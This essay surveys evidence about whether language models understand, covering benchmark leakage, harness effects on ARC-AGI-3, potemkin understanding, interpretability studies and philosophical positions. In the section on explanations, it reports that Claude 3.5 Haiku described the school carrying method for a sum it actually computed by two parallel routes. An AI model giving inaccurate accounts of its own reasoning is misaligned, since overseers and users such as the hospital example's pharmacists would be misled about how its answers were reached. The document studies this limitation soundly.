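| Ordinary test | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Answers have leaked | 90% | 70% | 1.3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Hidden obstacle | 20% | 2% | 10 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Passing a test is very weak evidence that a language model has the capacity being tested if its training text contained the answers. Failing is also very weak evidence that it lacks the capacity if something unrelated stops most systems from passing. Treating a pass as proof assumes that only systems with the capacity pass, and treating a failure as proof assumes that all of them do.

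### Obstacles that hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models watch for undeserved passes but mostly overlook undeserved failures. A model can fail undeservedly when a question demands a skill other than the one being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences than when they asked the models which was better English.

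A model may also answer wrongly because it has done too little computation. In one example, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because the (blank) are too big. An experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated rounds favoured the wrong answer, "jars", after a few rounds and the right one, "glow sticks", after more.

Comparisons with people can be unfair too. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one form of this bias as holding models to standards that humans would not meet either. Without practice, Lakretz's human subjects might not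 have met the standard set for the models.

Millière and Rathkopf call a second bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model has no real ability if it succeeds by a method unlike ours. The network that adds by rotating clock hands doesn't add the way a child does, but its method works for sums it has never seen, which a lookup table like Block's cannot do. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, the only undisputed examples, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement.

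An ingenious defender could blame any of a model's failures on some obstacle, so it seems fair to ask the defender to name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell provided a good case in 2024 when they changed the surface of a puzzle but kept its structure. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. They gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet began R, D, K, T, A, M and RDK became RDA, then DKT should become DKM.

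Models did worse on the shuffled version, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that this version requires counting positions, which models did badly unless they could run code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. If Webb and colleagues are right, models that can run code should recover most of the lost performance.

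### How far performance has gone

Many failures that once seemed to show a lack of understanding have disappeared. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of an earlier version of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. By September 2026 AI systems had solved every problem at least once and Epoch considered the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI reports a score of 98 per cent for its model GPT-6 Astra.

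Epoch has since turned to unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 that were still open in August 2026. Their answers can't have leaked, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. Mint reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has already solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and several hundred other open problems.

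In December, *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), from the Russian news site Nakanune.ru, added that researchers had used Google's Gemini to solve a covering problem from 1957, and that Anthropic says Claude proved a conjecture from 1979. The article also says that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Mint mentions only the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker result, so the article's other claims need confirmation.

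### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore, infer the goal and plan their moves (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence, the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder.

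ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September 2026, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. They come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a task and control what it can still see later. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows long. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the other. With the effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the other harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

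Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the same two memory features. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. This looks like a hidden obstacle, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support its finding.

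ARC Prize replied that a standard arrangement keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. It also holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both sides can be right, because one is judging the model with its notes and the other is judging the model with the memory its makers designed for it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's mind. On that view, the memory is part of the system we are judging.

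However, a harness can also contain the solution. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one in tests with Duke University, The Decoder reports. The harness apparently contained much of the strategy. It is reasonable to count an addition as part of the system only if it still helps with tasks its designers did not have in mind. Astra's memory features meet this standard, because they are not specific to any game and ARC Prize tested them outside the public set. The higher score is therefore good evidence that Astra can learn such games with its memory features, but not that the model can do so without them.

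A perfect score is also more than most people would get. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

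### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues ask when an exam meant for people can show that a model understands a concept. They think exams work on people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions will reveal the misunderstanding.

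"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and calls the correct interpretation f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f*. The name refers to fake villages whose façades supposedly impressed visitors.

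Suppose everyone believes one of three things about haiku, that they have lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or any three lines. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would show who has the right idea, because only they would say no. But if a machine could give any combination of yes and no answers about twenty poems, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible interpretations, and one right answer would still leave 524,288.

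Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Depending on the subject, the correct answers came from the researchers, economics students, behavioural scientists or an automatic check. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

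The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition. Mancoridis and colleagues double the figures for judging so that pure guessing scores 1. The table undoes the doubling.

| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
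| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Models were also tested on whether they agreed with themselves. They produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, said which it was. Their classification conflicted with what they had intended about 11 per cent of the time overall, but 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them correctly or with a slight error, as instructed, and graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones, and 33 per cent did for o3-mini. Because o3-mini did badly in this test but was almost perfectly consistent in the other, the two probably don't measure the same weakness.

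One objection is that stating a definition is too weak a test of understanding. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to judge examples correctly, the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they argue nobody who understood the concept would make, but their main results include no measured human error rate. That is a serious gap, because their argument depends on what humans would never do. Some physics students can state that two colliding bodies push each other equally hard, yet still say that a lorry pushes a car harder than the car pushes the lorry. Psychologists had to test people to learn that reciting the number words is a bad test of counting.

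Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) also question the use of exams meant for people in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, so the study's general warning doesn't depend on its exact figures. Those figures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on the models of 2026. The results show that a model can define concepts well and use them badly, but they don't show that today's best models still do.

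### People overrate their own understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, because many people found they couldn't explain what they had thought they understood. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell more for devices than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking a dish.

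The participants could use a zip but couldn't explain how it works, while the language models could explain a rhyme scheme but couldn't reliably use it. The finding shows that ordinary people can use something without being able to explain it or judge how well they understand it, but not that they make the models' mistakes. If a person who can't explain a lock still understands something about locks, a model's failure on one task doesn't show that it understands nothing about the subject.

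### What follows from uneven success

If understanding consists of several abilities, we should expect some systems to have only some of them. On this view, a model that can define a sonnet but can't write one has part of what we mean by understanding sonnets. We don't have to dismiss its correct definition as fake or its failures as slips. Someone who thinks understanding is all or nothing has to dismiss one or the other.

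But uneven success doesn't prove that understanding has parts. Searle could say that such a model has several abilities and no understanding, and test results alone can't refute him. Uneven success also doesn't show that a model's abilities divide up as ours do. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Later models that reason before answering do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the message is. People also overlook misprints in predictable sentences, but a gap as large as GPT-4's suggests that its skill at decoding wasn't separate from its skill at predicting text.

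Even the strongest results can be uneven. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow is correct but have struggled to learn anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that "the paper is not written for humans". A mathematician who found such a proof could normally explain its main idea. The system found the proof, but one badly written paper doesn't show that it can't explain it. To find out, someone would have to ask it for a clearer explanation and test whether the explanation held up under questioning.

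When abilities usually go together, we can test one and infer the others, which is why short exams are useful for testing people. Suppose pharmacists who explain a drug interaction correctly also get the dose right 98 times in 100, while a language model that explains it equally well gets the dose right 80 times in 100. A hospital that tested only the model's explanations, and judged them as it would a pharmacist's, would expect 2 wrong doses in every 100 but would get 20.

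## Layers of understanding inside language models

Testing a model's answers can't show how it produced them, so researchers also look inside the model. Dennett told the philosopher Henry Shevlin in 2019 that comprehension is "the product of multiple layers of competence" (*Interview with Daniel Dennett*). In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look for such layers and distinguish three tiers. In the first, a model has a concept, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. In the second, it tracks the state of a world by connecting things with one another and updating the connections when something changes. In the third, it has found a principle, a single rule that connects many facts.

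### Forming a concept

At each stage, a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. If the list had only two numbers, we could plot each text as a point on a graph. Researchers think many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and they call these directions features. Suppose the direction for "bridge" is (0.6, 0.8). To find how strongly a text activates it, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. A text at (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a text at (4, −3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0.

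Real models seem to represent more features than there are numbers in their list of activations, because the directions that represent features can overlap slightly. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large set of units while using only a few at a time. Each unit then often responds to one recognisable thing.

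In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature responded most strongly only to that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

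That answer shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but a switch that only made the model name the bridge might have produced the same answer. Evidence that a model uses a feature in an inference is more informative. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a case. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. Asked for one more symptom to check, it suggested disturbed vision, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a disorder of the bile system.

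If these features responded just as strongly to unrelated illnesses, or if suppressing them changed nothing, that would be evidence against calling them concepts. The method is also open to doubt, because autoencoders sometimes pick up statistical artefacts instead of anything the model uses, and experimenters often have to push a feature far outside its normal range to get an effect. The medical example is a single case with textbook symptoms.

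### Tracking the state of a world

Tracking a changing situation requires more than having concepts of the things in it. To study whether a model can do this, Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on written records of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Black can open at D3, which turns the white disc on D4 black. White can reply at C3, which turns it white again. The written record contains only "D3, C3", although the disc on D4 has changed colour twice.

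Li and colleagues trained the model only on such records, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned to continue them with legal moves, even after an opening left out of its training data. The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probes misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent of squares. When the researchers altered the activations as if one disc had the other colour, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

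A powerful probe might compute the board state on its own instead of reading it from the network. Simpler probes, which only look for a direction, did badly at first. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The first team had looked for "black" and "white", but the network represented each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player who moves next. Simple probes for these directions read the board almost perfectly.

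In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and found that the models learned similar features of the board, with accuracy of up to 99 per cent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the original network, in which it first updates its board and then uses the board to pick legal moves.

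However, some parts of the network apply narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its internal model of the board, perhaps because shortcuts that take less computation are then good enough.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues propose a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They give a trained network a little information about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. Two Othello positions can have different discs but the same legal next moves. A network that had learned the board should distinguish such positions when the new task depends on the discs, but the networks tended to treat them alike.

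The earlier experiments still hold, because changing the represented board did change the moves. But this result suggests that the board representation is mostly useful for the one task the network learned it for. The rats that explored an empty maze were better able to use what they had learned for a new purpose.

### Finding a principle

For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz look for a circuit that produces the right answer for a whole class of cases. Their main example is the small network that switched from memorising sums to adding by rotation, as on a clock. Larger models may do something related. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, like points on a spiral staircase. The position around the staircase could record a number's last digit, while the height records its approximate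 size.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a single sum, 36 + 59, through the model. Two routes ran in parallel:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
2. The other dealt with the last digits. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concluded that the sum ended in 5.
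3. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The second route uses something like a table of one-digit sums. The table's feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence of a principle than if the feature worked only on typed sums. No plus sign appears in such a reference, so the model must also have some way of recognising that it needs to add. The researchers could not yet explain how it does this.

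A circuit can carry out a principle and still have little influence on the model's answer. Beckmann and Queloz discuss studies in which models had a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to its subject matter often overrode that circuit. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Accurate predictions also aren't enough to show that a model has learned a principle. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, it didn't extrapolate as Newton's law requires.

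Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from word-for-word recall to general methods, many of which work at the same time. They think this undermines one reason for trusting a model's good record. When a person has succeeded in many cases, we can often assume that a few general ideas explain the success, but a model may have used a different shortcut each time.

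### An explanation that doesn't match the method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95, the researchers asked how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but the researchers found the same two parallel routes as before and no sign of carrying.

The Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests that the model separately learned to add and to explain addition. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed as training adjusted its internal connections. It therefore had no access to its own method of adding.

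Whether this is competence without comprehension depends on what the model was supposed to comprehend. It was wrong about its own method, but its explanation shows why 95 is the right answer and would earn a pupil full marks. If the model could also use that explanation to find a mistake in someone else's sum, that would be some evidence that it understands addition, though not that it understands how it adds.

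People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position had mattered. People also can't say how their brain retrieves the answer to 6 + 9.

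People are better at reporting how they reached an answer when they work in steps they can notice. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can truthfully report that she carried a 1, because she remembers writing it down. She and the model differ in how much of their own process they can report, but people also differ from one another in this. A single sum in a model from 2024 can't show how large the difference between people and models is in general.

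### Shallow and deep understanding

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds like an ordinary sentence until we try to say what it means. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) use it to show that people can process a sentence without understanding it deeply.

They locate shallow understanding in the brain's core language system, a set of areas in the left hemisphere that respond to language but not to arithmetic or music. These areas recognise words, work out how they fit together and build an approximate meaning. They respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about someone walking her dog, so they don't seem to check whether a sentence makes sense in the world. People with severe damage to these areas can lose much of their language and still reason well.

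Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding begins when the language system passes information to other systems, a process they call exportation. Some represent what other people think, and others represent places or physical objects. When we read that a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another, the language system can work out who did what to what. To picture how he did it, such as by scraping the glue off with a knife or pressing the pieces together, we need systems that also deal with real objects.

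Casto and colleagues want others to test this hypothesis. Some older studies seemed to show that sentences activate the brain's systems for movement and perception, but some of those findings depended heavily on the task, and others failed to replicate. The proposal also allows for a lot of variation, because people don't always need deep understanding. A shallow grasp is often enough to exchange pleasantries with a receptionist.

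A machine would have something similar if the part that handles text passed information to a part that models the situation, and if that second part also worked with other kinds of input, such as pictures or measurements. We could test this by disabling the second part, which should leave the machine able to write fluent sentences about glue but unable to identify which piece of wood is sticky. The second part could be inside the same network, as the Othello network's board is, but that board has only one source of information and one use, so it is at best a very small step in this direction. A language model connected to a camera and a physics simulator would come closer if its answers depended on what the simulator calculated.

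Some of the mixed results on whether models can follow other people's beliefs fit this picture. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". An older model, GPT-3.5, correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to realise that she could see the popcorn. In later work, many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag implies, so the model could apparently keep track of a belief but often failed to work out what a person can see through a transparent bag.

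### Three positions on machine understanding

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the connection between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When one islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus does not know what to say, because it has never connected those words with bears or sticks.

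Bender still denies that language models understand. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call them machines for extruding synthetic text. Academic publishers have taken a related view. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) quotes policies that call the models "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

Current models can give sensible advice about bears, although Bender and Koller could reply that the models' training text is full of such advice. The Othello network poses a harder problem for their view, because it built a usable model of a board from records of moves alone. They could fairly answer that nothing connects this internal board with real discs, but they would then have to give up the suggestion that a system trained on text learns only which words go together. Many models now also learn from images, so an argument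 about training on text alone doesn't apply to them. Keller and Eisenmann add that a system isn't necessarily simple just because its training goal is. Natural selection, for example, produced brains by favouring whatever leaves more descendants.

A second group credits models with understanding in limited areas. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, think models meet the conditions for some kinds of understanding but lack the human drive to explain a great deal with a few principles. Lin is more cautious. He separates competence at tasks from agency and warns against treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires. He also objects to the publishers' wording because it treats critical thinking as all-or-nothing.

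Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that sophisticated language models understand, know, believe, want and intend. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as putting ChatGPT "on par with humans" as a linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what the models plainly do, such as answering questions, and reason that answering requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and so on through a network of connected states. They reject objections such as "it is just a next-word predictor" because one could equally say that a brain is just a collection of cells.

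They are right that a low-level description doesn't rule out a higher-level one. The adding circuit is made of switches and still adds. But their chain of inferences relies on connections that hold in people, and the arithmetic study gives a reason to check whether each one holds in a machine. When a person tells us how she added two numbers, we usually infer that she added them that way. That inference failed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described a different method from the one it used.

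In the years before his death in April 2024, Dennett wrote about language models mostly to warn about them. In 2019 he had told Shevlin that deep learning produced remarkable new "fabrics" that were not yet agents, and that Google Translate had stunning competence but "no comprehension yet". In an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he called systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted penalties for those who make them. He observed that even experts find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly. He worried that people would trust such systems as they trust one another, which is a danger whether or not the systems understand anything. His gradualism lets us say that a model "sorta" understands, but it doesn't settle how much.

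### Four verdicts on one model

The findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku are that it gives the right sum, reaches it by two parallel routes, uses part of the same mechanism to date a journal, and misdescribes its method. Even if everyone accepts these findings, each of the four positions on boundaries leads to a different conclusion about whether the model understands addition.

| Position | Verdict | What could change it |
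|---|---|---|
| One sharp line, as Searle draws it | No. The numerals mean something only to the people who use the model. | Evidence that the machine has the brain's power to produce meaning, but no test score |
| A smooth continuum | Somewhat. It understands more than an adding circuit and less than a pupil who can also check her own method. | Better or worse results on a wider range of tasks |
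| Many discontinuities | It has a reusable way of adding and can state the school method, but the first does not inform the second. No overall verdict is needed. | Discovery of a mechanism that connects the two |
| Useful interpretation | Yes, when we predict its answers. We should not rely on its account of how it got them. | Cases in which treating it as understanding addition leads to wrong predictions |

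People who hold the second, third and fourth positions could agree about everything the model will do next. If they listed the abilities they expected it to have without using the word "understands", their lists might be identical, and the remaining dispute would largely be about that word. If one of them expected the model to notice a mistake in its own sum and another did not, they would have a factual disagreement that an experiment could settle.

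Searle's disagreement with the others is harder to classify. He could accept the same list of abilities and still deny that the model's states are about numbers. He is making a substantive claim about what produces meaning, but tests of behaviour can't settle it. Bender and Koller's claim is partly testable, since it implies that a system trained only on text will lack some abilities. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

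### Deciding without the word

The hospital can test a model without waiting for philosophers to agree. Lin recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform and what kind of agency people attribute to it. For a model that answers questions about drugs, the hospital could measure separately how often it explains an interaction correctly, how often it gets a dose right, whether it identifies its own mistakes, and whether its account of its reasoning predicts what it does in similar cases.

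Suppose the model explains drug interactions well but gets 200 doses wrong in every 1,000. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 95 per cent of the mistakes, 10 wrong doses still reach patients. If connecting the model to a dose calculator reduces its mistakes to 20, only one wrong dose reaches patients. These invented figures assume that the pharmacist stays equally alert when mistakes become rare, which the hospital would have to check. The profile also shows which of the model's statements are unreliable. If its explanations of its own method are as unreliable as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum, the pharmacist should check the dose itself, however convincing the model's derivation seems.

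Responsibility depends on different conditions. We hold a pharmacist responsible because she can recognise a reason to refuse, answer for what she did, and lose her licence. A model might sometimes recognise a reason to refuse, but it has no licence to lose and can't compensate a patient. The hospital should therefore name a person who answers for each dose. Even Cappelen and Dever's view wouldn't remove that duty, since a hospital also answers for the work of its human staff, who clearly have minds.
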